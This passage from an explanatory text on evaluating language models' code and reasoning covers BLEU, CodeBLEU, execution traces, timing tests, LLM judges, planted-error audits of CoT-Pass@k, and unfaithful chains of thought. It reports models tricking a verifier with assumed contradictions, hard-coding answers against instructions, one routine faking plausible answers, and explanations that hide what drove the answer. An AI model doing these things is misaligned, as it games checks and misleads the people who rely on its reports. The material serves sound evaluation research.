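The judge rejected 12 of Gemini's 43 verified Dafny programs (28%) for using the wrong algorithm or tricking the verifier. A program could use the wrong algorithm by, for example, implementing union-find, a structure that tracks which items belong to the same group, without the path compression that makes it fast. It could trick the verifier by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The paper doesn't report how many programs failed for each reason.

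The judge's instructions also forbid calling a ready-made function for the algorithm. Under that rule, `by_gcd` would fail a task that asked for Euclid's algorithm, because `math.gcd` does the work. A program that does the divisions itself would pass:

```python
def by_euclid(cards=20, envelopes=17):
    a, b = cards, envelopes
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return cards * envelopes // a
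```

### BLEU on code

The simplest automatic check compares a program's text with a reference program. The BLEU scores below use `by_gcd` as the reference. Each name, number and symbol counts as a word, and all the functions are given the same name before scoring.

| Program | BLEU |
|---|---|
| `by_euclid` | 0.43 |
| `by_constant` | 0.43 |
| `by_search` | 0.33 |

The hard-coded answer, `by_constant`, scores as well as a full implementation of the intended method. Most of the matches come from the first line, which all the programs share. That line makes up most of `by_constant`, so the program scores well despite the brevity penalty.

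Programs by different models can use the same algorithm even when their text differs greatly. In *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked 15 models to implement well-known algorithms by name. In one comparison of programs by different models, the average text similarity was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, an LLM judge found that about 80% of 2,215 pairs took the same approach.

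### CodeBLEU: adding syntax and data flow

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combined BLEU with three other comparisons:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted match compares single words and gives programming keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other words. The syntax match compares abstract syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest, such as an assignment inside a loop. It ignores names and measures the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The data-flow match measures the same share for links that show which variables each value comes from. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1 for BLEU, 0.1 for the weighted match, and 0.4 each for the syntax and data-flow matches.

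In one example, a function should return the average of a list but returns the wrong variable. It scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax match, so only the data flow reveals the mistake. In another example, the candidate differs from the reference only in a variable name. It scores 76 on BLEU and 88 on CodeBLEU with equal weights.

Data flow is also useful for the card and envelope programs, but a rule that rejected every answer without a link from the inputs would reject both of them, even though `by_search` works for any pack sizes. In `by_constant`, the answer comes from a number in the code. In `by_search`, the value of `n` comes from 1 and from earlier values of `n`. The pack sizes only determine when the loop stops, which this kind of graph doesn't record.

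CodeBLEU also lowers the score of `by_euclid`, because the reference's call to `math.gcd` is missing from its syntax tree. CodeBLEU measures how similarly two programs are written, and the same algorithm can be written in many ways.

Ren and colleagues found that CodeBLEU correlated slightly better than BLEU with programmers' ratings on three tasks (0.97 to 0.98, against 0.92 to 0.97). They tested only three or four systems per task, too few to establish such a small difference.

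In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in which programmers rated how helpful each piece of code was. They used two datasets, CoNaLa, which contains mostly one-line Python answers to questions from the website Stack Overflow, and another with longer programs that describe cards in the game Hearthstone. There were only seven sets of model outputs, so the researchers made more by replacing some of a model's programs with better or worse ones. They counted how often a metric and the programmers' ratings gave different results about which of two sets was better, or about whether the difference was significant.

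| Metric | Disagreement on CoNaLa | Disagreement on Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| ChrF (compares runs of characters) | 8.5% | 28.3% |
| ROUGE-L | 10.7% | 20.9% |
| CodeBLEU | 16.5% | 62.5% |
| BLEU | 18.0% | 45.1% |

CodeBLEU's poor result on Hearthstone came mainly from missed differences. It showed no significant difference in 356 of 435 comparisons, and the programmers disagreed with three-quarters of those results. When it showed a difference, they disagreed in only 5 of 79 cases. The test was hard because all the Hearthstone sets came from two models of similar quality. The ratings in both papers measured code quality, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that CodeBLEU can identify a program's algorithm.

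### Sorting programs by method

An evaluator can assign each program to a class instead of measuring similarity. The study by Al-Khalili and colleagues, the source of the earlier examples of searches and bare constants, uses six classes. The first three count as grounded in mathematical rules.

| Class | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function for the concept | `by_gcd` |
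| From scratch | Implements such a function itself | `by_euclid` |
| Primitive | Solves a simple problem with basic arithmetic | `17 * 20` for the cards in 17 packs |
| Brute force | Tries possible values without guidance | `by_search` |
| No logic | Returns a result without computing it | `by_constant` |
| Disorganised | Combines incoherent steps | – |

The researchers labelled 300 programs by hand. They agreed poorly when they labelled whole programs, so they labelled each line instead and used a fixed rule to derive the program's class from the line labels. They then trained a small classifier on 210 of the programs, using counts of features such as function calls, imports and unused variables. On the other 90, it chose the right class 81% of the time, compared with 73% for o3-mini as an LLM judge. The difference is only about seven programs, but the classifier is also cheaper to run.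 It did worst on the disorganised class, where it found only 16% of the cases.

Applied to all the programs for the more complex problems in ASDiv, the classifier gave these results:

| Model | Ungrounded programs | Conceptual programs that were right | "No logic" programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 91.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 86% | 63.6% |
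| StarCoder2 15B | 29% | 48% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 35.7% | 57.5% |

StarCoder2 and Llama did better when they wrote down an answer than when they called a mathematical function. The researchers read 20 of these two models' conceptual programs and found that 18 used the wrong concept. Some of Llama's from-scratch programs computed a greatest common divisor when the question asked for a least common multiple, or the reverse. A program therefore counts as "grounded" if it uses some mathematical rule, even if the problem needs a different one.

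On the harder MATH-500 problems, the share of conceptual programs fell by about half for the three models tested, and searches and bare answers became about twice as common. Some of this change may be due to classification errors, because the researchers had trained and tested the classifier only on ASDiv programs. Many of the GPT-4o-mini programs labeled "no logic" worked out the answer in ordinary language in comments, so the label doesn't prove memorization.

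### Who decides which algorithm to expect?

These six classes don't identify particular algorithms. In October 2026, Maveli and colleagues reported a test that comes closer. A judge assigned each program to one category from a fixed list of techniques, with 18 categories for the short problems in HumanEval and MBPP and 24 for the harder ones in LiveCodeBench. The test covered programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini wrote for 150 of the short problems and 75 of the LiveCodeBench problems.

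The program's category matched the expected one in 80.6% of cases on the short problems (358 of 444) and 61.0% on LiveCodeBench (114 of 187). Two models could produce at most 300 cases on the first set and 150 on the second, so either the description or the totals must be wrong.

A more basic problem is that the judge also predicted the expected category from the problem statement. A mismatch may therefore mean that the program uses another suitable algorithm or that the judge predicted badly, and even a match may mean that the judge made the same mistake twice. If a judge predicted number theory for the card and envelope question, `by_search` would count as a mismatch, although the question doesn't rule out a search.

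The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-4.1 replaced a Gemini model as the judge, the match rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 82.2% to 69.9% on MBPP and from 77.5% to 53.7% on LiveCodeBench. The paper attributes this to judges favouring models from their own family. The rates could also have fallen because the two judges predicted different expected categories.

*Pseudo2CodeQA* (2026) provides pseudocode with its problems, outlining the algorithm in structured steps. The judge can then compare the program with a stated algorithm instead of a predicted one. The paper studies faithfulness to the algorithm separately from correct output.

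### Comparing execution traces

A trace records the values a program computes as it runs. *Feedback Generation for Performance Problems in Introductory Programming Assignments* (Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger, 2014) used traces to identify students' strategies. A teacher marks the key values in a sample program. A student's program matches the sample if, on the same input, it produces those values in the same order and at corresponding places in the code.

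One exercise asks whether two strings are anagrams. Some students sorted both strings and compared them, some counted each letter, and others removed the letters of one string from the other. For the sorting strategy, the teacher marks only the sorted string, so programs can use bubble sort, binary insertion sort or a library function, which is fine for this exercise. To distinguish bubble sort from merge sort, the teacher would also have to mark the intermediate states of the list.

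The researchers applied the method to 2,316 correct programs for three exercises. They described 16 strategies in 95 minutes, after reading only 66 of the programs (about 3%), and report that every program matched the right strategy. The method partly guarantees complete coverage, because the teacher adds a new strategy whenever a program matches none.

For Euclid's algorithm with 20 and 17, the natural values to mark are the remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0. `by_euclid` produces exactly these, and `by_constant` produces only 340. The trace of `by_gcd` contains the call to `math.gcd` and its result, 1, so the teacher would have to list that call as an accepted alternative.

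A matching rule that allowed other values between 3, 2, 1 and 0 would accept `by_search` as Euclid's algorithm. The search repeatedly computes the remainder of `n` divided by 20, which is 3 when `n` is 3, 2 when `n` is 22, 1 when `n` is 41 and 0 when `n` is 60, so the four values appear in the right order. Requiring one expression to produce these four values and no others prevents the false match.

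### Measuring how running time grows

An evaluator can also run a program on larger and larger inputs and measure how its running time grows. The table counts the main operations for three pairs of pack sizes:

| Pack sizes | Divisions in `by_euclid` | Numbers tried in `by_search` | Either in `by_constant` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 13 | 6 | 273 | 0 |
| 144 and 89 | 10 | 12,816 | 0 |
| 987 and 610 | 14 | 602,070 | 0 |

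The pack sizes in each row are about seven times as large as in the row before. The search takes about 47 times as long, while Euclid's algorithm needs only four more divisions. `by_gcd` should behave much like `by_euclid`, and `by_constant` doesn't slow down.

The choice of inputs also affects this timing test. Euclid's algorithm needs only two divisions for consecutive pack sizes such as 1,000 and 999, however large they are, so its running time would look as flat as that of `by_constant`. The search needs only 2,000 tries for pack sizes such as 1,000 and 2,000, so it looks much less wasteful than it usually is.

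*CASET* (Mehta and Aryan, 2024) automated this check for courses that require a particular algorithm, such as binary search instead of linear search. The tool records a program's execution on inputs of different lengths, fits several curves and picks the one with the smallest error. For bubble sort, the error of a straight line was 25 times that of a quadratic curve. For one version of merge sort, the correct curve, n log n, had an error only 9% smaller than the quadratic one. All the inputs had fewer than 100 items, a range in which these two curves can look similar. Longer inputs would help, but recording bubble sort alone took two hours.

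The shape of the input can also make the difference easier to measure. Maveli and colleagues timed programs for ten graph algorithms, which work on networks of points and links, and fitted the formula

running time ∝ nᵏ

where n is the number of points. In dense networks the number of links grows with n², so an efficient program that goes through the links takes about as long as a wasteful one that checks every pair of points. In sparse networks, k is about 1 for the efficient program and about 2 for the wasteful one. Most of the models' programs grew at roughly the textbook rate.

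Running time is good for exposing wasteful methods, but it can't identify an algorithm without other evidence. Different running times don't always mean different algorithms. Ten models' programs for Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points in a graph with the smallest total edge weight, fell into a fast group and a slow group, and each group resembled a correct reference implementation of Prim's. Programs that use different strategies can also scale the same way. In the anagram exercise, they can all take time proportional to the square of the input length.

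### Programs that only appear to compute an answer

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (September 2026) examined where programs got the answers they returned. They gave 992 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, to Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They told the models not to insert known answers or revise their code. Eight combinations of model, coding tool and prompt produced 7,593 programs.

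An automatic analysis of the code classified 38.4% of the programs as not computing the value they returned. The share ranged from 4.7% to 87.0% across configurations, and from 4.7% to 28.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone.

The 38.4% figure is rough. It leaves out 246 programs that contained a real computation but returned a constant instead. The analysis also classed 1,216 programs as never setting an answer, but the paper's tables imply that 36 of them returned the correct answer, so the analysis must have missed some values that came from elsewhere in the code.

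Only 900 of the 6,981 returned answers were right, so a test of the output would have rejected most of the programs. But it would have accepted the 92 programs that, like `by_constant`, had the right answer written into the code. These gave about a tenth of the right answers, and nearly all of them were for the early problems, whose answers are widely discussed online.

In one configuration, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that applied fixed arithmetic to a problem's number to produce a plausible-looking answer, without using the problem itself. It used this routine for 792 problems and got every one wrong. A search for constants wouldn't find these programs, because they calculate each value. They were detectable because they ran about a thousand times faster than genuine attempts.

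The study ran each configuration only once, used inexpensive models and gave them no explicit way to report that they couldn't solve a problem. The percentages may not apply to stronger models or to models that can test and revise their code.

### When a different algorithm is acceptable

One objection to all these checks is that a different algorithm may be just as good as the intended one. For packs of 20 and 17, `by_search` finishes almost instantly and is easy to understand. Bubble sort is adequate for a list of ten items, and Python's sorting function uses a simple insertion sort on short stretches of a list.

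Sometimes a correct program must use a different algorithm from the reference. *AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) changes the constraints of known competition problems so that the original reference algorithm no longer works. A score for similarity to that reference would rank a model that recalls the familiar solution and fails above one that adapts and succeeds.

Whether to require an algorithm depends on why the evaluator cares about it. If the reason is speed, a time limit on large inputs is fairer than requiring a specific algorithm, because it accepts any method that is fast enough. It would reject bubble sort on a million items without penalising a good alternative to merge sort. If users need another property, such as low memory use, the evaluator can add it to the specification and test it directly.

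Naming the algorithm in the problem statement is justified when the evaluator wants to test that algorithm. An instructor teaching binary search can reasonably reject a linear search that returns the right position, and the designer of a benchmark of classical algorithms can reject union-find without path compression. The problem statement should also specify whether library functions are allowed, because that determines whether `by_gcd` passes.

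## Testing the measure before trusting it

Most of the measures described so far depend on a program or an LLM judge to decide, for example, whether two steps match or whether some code uses the intended algorithm. These verdicts could be wrong. Before relying on them, an evaluator can compare them with experts' verdicts and check how they change when solutions contain planted errors (mistakes added on purpose).

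### Agreement with experts

For graded scores, researchers usually report a correlation with experts' scores, as they did for the MedThink-Bench judge and the PRISM-Physics graph score. For yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest figure is the percentage of cases where the measure's verdict matches the experts'. This percentage is misleading when most chains of thought are sound. If 90 out of 100 are sound, a judge that approves all of them matches the experts 90% of the time without checking anything.

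Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the experts and the judge would agree if their verdicts were unrelated but their approval rates stayed the same. Here the experts approve 90% of chains and the judge approves 100%, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

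A judge that instead rejects ten chains, six of them flawed, agrees with the experts on 86 sound chains and 6 flawed ones, or 92%. That is only two points more, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of solutions that are sound. A judge that correctly classifies 90% of sound chains and 90% of flawed ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the chains are sound, but only 0.59 if 90% are sound. This makes it worth reporting, alongside kappa, how often the judge approves a flawed chain and how often it rejects a sound one.

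The experts also need to agree with each other, or there is no reliable standard to compare the judge with. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement in *Beyond Output Correctness* for CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark for testing evaluators of reasoning about code. It has 732 chains of thought in four datasets. Two reuse DeepSeek-R1's chains and the labels from *Are They All Good?*. For the other two, GPT-4o wrote 139 chains for summarising code and 252 for finding bugs. Three experts labelled each of these chains independently, then discussed their disagreements.

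With three people, Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula but counts agreement between pairs. On the summaries, the experts disagreed about 6 of the 139 chains. A two-to-one split leaves one agreeing pair out of three, so observed agreement is (133 + 6/3) / 139 = 97.1%. The final labels were 112 sound and 27 flawed, which makes chance agreement about 68.7% and kappa 0.91. For the bug-finding chains, kappa was 0.95. These figures show that the labels are consistent, but the experts had written the guidelines together, so any misconception they shared would be in the labels too.

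### Evaluators that did little better than guessing

Li and colleagues used the labels to test existing evaluators. The table shows each evaluator's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen sound chain above a randomly chosen flawed one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Evaluator | Writing functions | SWE-bench tasks | Summarising code | Finding bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
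| ReCEval | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SocREval | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| CaSE | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| VERA | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The researchers then examined the mistakes of ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE, counting any score in the upper half of an evaluator's range as high. They found 709 missed errors (flawed chains with high scores) and 360 false alarms (sound chains with low scores). If each evaluator scored all 732 chains, 66% of the scores for sound chains were high, compared with 63% for flawed ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.03.

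GPT-5.2 diagnosed each mistake and helped sort the diagnoses into five causes, which can overlap. People checked 65 of the diagnoses and accepted 61.

| Cause | Evaluators affected | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check claims against the code base, documentation or specification | all three | missed errors (85%) |
| Doesn't notice that a task is ambiguous and the reasoning overconfident | all three | missed errors (77%) |
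| Combines the scores of steps badly | ReCEval, CaSE | false alarms (75%) |
| Grades against an answer the judge wrote itself | SocREval | missed errors (97%) |
| Misreads statements about code | ReCEval | false alarms (91%) |

The third cause has no easy remedy. ReCEval takes the lowest score of any step, so one misjudged step can give a sound chain a low score. CaSE takes the average, so a fatal error in one step out of ten may lower the score by only a tenth. The fourth cause is that mistakes the two models share go unnoticed, as also happens with references written by a model.

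VERA is the researchers' own evaluator, designed to avoid these problems. A judge model rates the chain from 1 to 10 and can search the web to check technical claims. If the rating is r, the base score is

p = (r − 1) / 9

A second call to the model rates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4 and h is below 0.5, VERA adds the negative term a × (2h − 1) to the score. The final score can't go below 0.

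Suppose a model handles the earlier task about trailing path separators by removing both, without mentioning the ambiguity. With r = 8, a = 0.8 and h = 0.25, the base score is 0.78, the penalty is 0.4 and the final score is 0.38.

Checking claims made the larger difference. Without it, VERA's result on the SWE-bench tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Even the full version ranks a flawed chain above a sound one in roughly three of ten comparisons. It may also do somewhat worse on new data, because Li and colleagues based its design on mistakes that other evaluators made on this benchmark.

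Expert labels may not separate sound reasoning from a correct final answer. Li and colleagues tested how well each evaluator's score predicts each of the two. For the function-writing tasks, the two sets of figures are identical for all seven evaluators in the paper. Unless this is a copying error, the experts probably labelled the reasoning sound exactly when the program worked. A judge that ignored the reasoning and only tested the program would then agree perfectly with the experts on these tasks.

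### Designing planted errors

To find out whether a judge reads the reasoning, the evaluator needs solutions in which the reasoning and the answer come apart. These are rare on easy problems, but an evaluator can make them by damaging a sound solution. Take this solution to the card and envelope question:

> 20 ÷ 17 leaves 3, 17 ÷ 3 leaves 2, and 3 ÷ 2 leaves 1, so the gcd is 1. 20 × 17 = 340. Answer: 340.

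| Version | Change | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | sound | right |
| Wrong number inside | "17 ÷ 3 leaves 4" | flawed | right |
| End removed | stops after "3 ÷ 2 leaves 1", then gives 340 | incomplete | right |
| Wrong final answer | "Answer: 341" | sound up to the answer | wrong |
| Wrong answer carried through | "20 × 17 = 341. Answer: 341" | flawed | wrong |

The test needs the clean version because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. Comparing versions of the same solution keeps difficulty and style constant.

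A simple program can make all these changes without relying on a model to write the errors, but a lone wrong number may look like a typo. *C2-Faith* (2026) instead has a language model rewrite one step so that it sounds plausible but doesn't follow from the step before. The step comes from the middle of the solution so that a judge can't succeed by reading only the beginning or the end. All three judges it tested caught 79.8% of these errors.

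*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) goes further and asks a model to give a correct answer with an entirely wrong explanation, and to present that explanation as right. These errors may be more realistic, but someone has to check the model's output because it may accidentally write a valid explanation or change the answer.

These designs test whether a judge recognises sound reasoning. A measure of whether a solution uses the intended method should also be tested on correct solutions that use another method, such as a search through the multiples of 20, which it should not credit as Euclid's algorithm. It should also be tested on solutions that use the intended method but word it differently or change the order of steps harmlessly, which it should still count as the intended method.

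### CoT-Pass@k: adding a judge to pass@k

CoT-Pass@k shows why these tests matter. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed it to stop lucky guesses from earning credit. If d of n attempts have both a right answer and a chain of thought that a judge approves, then

CoT-Pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

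This is the usual estimate of pass@k with d in place of the number of right answers. In the earlier example, 4 right answers in 200 attempts gave a pass@100 of 0.94. If only one of the four has a sound chain, then

CoT-Pass@100 = 1 − C(199, 100) / C(200, 100) = 1 − 100/200 = 0.50

That assumes a perfect judge. If the judge also approves one of the three flawed chains, the score is 0.75, and if it approves all of them, the score is 0.94 again.

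The judge is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model prompted to look for errors even when the final answer is correct. It judges each chain three times, and Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one approval, a majority, or all three. They point out that if a judge wrongly approves a flawed chain with probability p, it does so three times in a row with probability p³, which is under 3% for p = 0.3. But this calculation assumes that the three mistakes are independent, and a judge that doesn't notice a certain kind of error may miss it every time.

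### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Wen and colleagues wanted the metric for a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. In 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* examined whether this training takes models beyond the abilities of the base model they started from.

As Wen and colleagues describe its findings, the trained model does better on pass@1, but the base model eventually overtakes it as k grows. The suggested explanation is that the base model can already produce all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training makes it produce them more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

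Wen and colleagues object that at large k, the base model gets many answers right by luck. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@k up to k = 1,024.

In one example, the problem is about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model's solution included the false claim that such a rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480. The judge rejected the solution for both errors.

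They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers could improve reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 80% of the time while flawed ones do so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.5, and sound chains average 0.3 above it and flawed ones 0.3 below. The training method, GRPO, makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, so it favours sound chains even though the reward depends only on the answer.

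This explains how sound reasoning can become more common on the training problems. It doesn't show that the model learns reasoning the base model couldn't produce, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee improvement on new problems. In their training run, the model came to answer many training questions correctly nearly every time, but for a typical question, the judge approved only about 70% of the chains that led to right answers. Once nearly every answer to a question is correct, the reward no longer distinguishes sound chains from flawed ones.

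The evidence is also mixed across benchmarks. The trained model had little advantage on MATH-500 and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. When reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on a stronger model's solutions, CoT-Pass@k did not clearly rise in mathematics at large k, although pass@k rose on programming problems.

The argument about AIME depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked many of its verdicts by hand, concentrating on questions where the model had some right answers but the judge had approved none of the chains. Checking these questions is a good way to find sound chains that the judge wrongly rejected, but it can't reveal flawed chains that the judge wrongly approved, because the judge approved no chains on them.

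### An audit with planted errors

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026), Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested the judge with planted errors. They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two small models (Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B) for problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program turned each solution into the five versions in the table above. The wrong numbers were near misses, such as numbers off by one or two, or with two digits swapped. The number changed inside the chain never appeared in the question or the answer.

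Three judges assessed every version three times, using the metric's original instructions with a short addition for the non-English problems. The table shows how often a majority of their verdicts approved the solution.

| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The metric's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number inside | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| End removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
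| Wrong final answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer carried through | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number inside the chain made no detectable difference to any judge. Requiring three approvals didn't help either. Qwen3.6 then approved 81.2% of the clean chains and 81.0% of those with a wrong number, which suggests its mistakes are far from independent.

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did flag wrong final answers. The metric's own judge approved most of them, although this matters less in practice because CoT-Pass@k discards wrong answers before counting approvals. The judge also gave inconsistent verdicts on 22% of the clean solutions it judged three times.

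Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the verdicts of the two larger judges depend mainly on whether the chain agrees with the answer. The last two rows offer some support for this, since both judges approved more wrong answers when the whole chain supported them. But V4-Flash's approval rose only from 18% to 25%, far short of the 93% for clean solutions. Its verdicts seem to depend much more on whether the answer is correct than on whether the chain agrees with it. The judge may be solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

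Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6% of the chains behind right answers by the older Qwen2.5 models, so the audit doesn't show that the judges ignore reasoning altogether. Qwen3.6 may detect large faults, such as treating every rhombus as a square, but miss one wrong digit in a solution of 10,000 tokens or more. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether each altered number affected the later steps, so some of these errors may have been harmless. The higher detection rate in *C2-Faith*, where the planted step is illogical, fits this reading.

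### Do stronger judges do better?

The audit didn't include the leading companies' strongest models, but *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* did. It tested nine models on grading mathematics solutions that had correct answers but planted flaws in the reasoning: a missing premise, a missing step, steps in a shuffled order, or circular reasoning. GPT-5 recognised 51.6% of these solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, recognised 83.4%. All nine were right at least 90% of the time when the reasoning and the answer were either both valid or both invalid.

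Missing steps were the hardest flaw for the models to detect, and the 195 people who graded a set of easier problems were close to chance at detecting them. In some cases, the grader may have noticed the gap but thought the solution was allowed to leave that step out. An evaluator who removes steps to test a judge should therefore state in the judge's instructions which steps a solution must include.

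The study also tested directly whether right answers mislead judges. The researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to the final answer. Depending on the model, between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts switched to rejection. Only the final answer had changed, so the right answer had contributed to those approvals.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises the related concern that a judge may not be able to assess the reasoning if it can't work out whether the answer is correct. An evaluator can examine this by reporting the judge's results separately for problems the judge can and can't solve on its own.

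### What the judge adds to the score

Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the final metric. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, CoT-Pass@64 averaged 19.7 points below pass@64 for four Qwen2.5 models, but 4.1 points below for six newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

This is partly because Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of the newer models' chains with right answers, compared with 61.6% of the older models' chains. The newer models may reason better, or they may make errors that the judge fails to detect, and the metric can't distinguish between the two.

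When pass@k counts only right answers whose reasoning a judge approves, a question with 64 attempts and k = 64 earns full credit if the judge approves just one. If a model gets 40 right answers, the judge can reject the reasoning behind 39 of them without lowering the score. Reporting the share of right answers whose reasoning the judge approves avoids this problem.

Token limits also affect the result. If a judge reaches its limit before giving a verdict, the solution may fail to get a majority of approvals even though no verdict went against it. Gemma 4 ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its judgments of the solutions to competition problems that Qwen3.5 wrote in its long-reasoning mode. In that mode, the average gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 for four newer models was 5.7 points with Gemma 4 as the judge and 1.4 with Qwen3.6. Counting Gemma 4's unfinished judgments as approvals would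 remove nearly all of the 5.7-point gap.

The models under test also need enough tokens. On the English AIME problems, raising their limit from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens lifted pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, while the gap stayed at zero.

The newer models in this comparison had at most 9 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical, so the gap could differ for larger models or for code. The audit shows that CoT-Pass@k is weak evidence for the claim that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, not that the claim is false. The evidence is especially weak for newer models, for which CoT-Pass@k gives nearly the same result as pass@k.

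Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks for any metric that uses a judge to assess reasoning. The first is to publish how the judge responds to solutions with planted errors but correct final answers. Several hundred solutions are enough, and their own test used about a sixth as many judge tokens as Qwen3.6 used in the main comparison. The second is to report the metric next to the version without a judge, at more than one token limit and both with and without extended reasoning.

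### Correcting a score for known errors

The results of a planted-error test can also correct a score. Suppose the judge approves a share s of sound chains and a share f of flawed ones. If it approves a share q of a model's chains, the estimated share that are really sound is

(q − f) / (s − f)

For example, if the judge approves 95% of clean chains, 30% of chains with planted errors and 82% of the model's chains, the estimate is (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 80%. The correction's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors match the model's real ones. If s and f are equal, as they were for V4-Flash with a wrong number inside the chain, the formula divides by zero, and the judge's approval rate can't be used to estimate how many chains have that kind of error.

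A small test gives an imprecise estimate of how often a judge catches errors. If a judge catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

### A checklist and a reporting table

1. Decide what the measure should detect (a wrong answer, an unsound step or a different method) and which verdict each kind of test solution should get.
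2. Have at least two experts label a sample independently, preferably people who didn't write the reference. Report their kappa before they discuss disagreements.
3. Compare the measure with the experts' labels, separately for solutions with right and wrong answers.
4. Plant several kinds of error in sound solutions without changing the answer, and include the clean versions.
5. Add correct solutions by other methods, and reworded solutions by the intended one.
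6. Repeat some judgments to see whether the verdict changes, and count the judgments that end without one.
7. Run the tests again after changing the judge, its instructions or the kind of model under test.

The table shows what to report, with the audit's results for Qwen3.6 as an example. Gaps in the right-hand column mark tests that the audit didn't include.

| What to report | Qwen3.6 as judge of CoT-Pass@k |
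|---|---|
| Number and source of test solutions | 720, by two Qwen3.5 models, mathematics only |
| Kappa between experts, and between judge and experts | not measured |
| Approval of clean solutions | 98% |
| Approval with a planted error and a right answer | 98% (wrong number inside), 92% (end removed) |
| Approval with a wrong answer | 34% (final answer only), 54% (carried through) |
| Credit for a correct solution by another method | not measured |
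| Recognition of the intended method in other words | not measured |
| Split verdicts on the same clean solution | 2% |
| Judgments without a verdict | 8.5% |
| Average gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 | 19.7 points (older models), 4.1 points (newer models) |

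## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model's written steps can match the reference perfectly even if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. For example, a model asked for the least common multiple of 20 and 17 might have memorized 340 from its training text and write out Euclid's algorithm only because solutions to such questions usually include it. Its step recall would be 1 and every step would be true, but it would have given the same answer without them.

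Such reasoning is unfaithful because it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency from necessity. Written reasoning is sufficient if it contains enough information to determine the answer, and necessary if the model uses it to reach that answer. A reader can judge sufficiency from the text, but testing necessity requires changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, because a model that ignores its steps can write the same text as one that relies on them.

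### The first tests

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested faithfulness by changing the worked multiple-choice examples in the prompt, reordering the options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified it in their explanations without mentioning the pattern.

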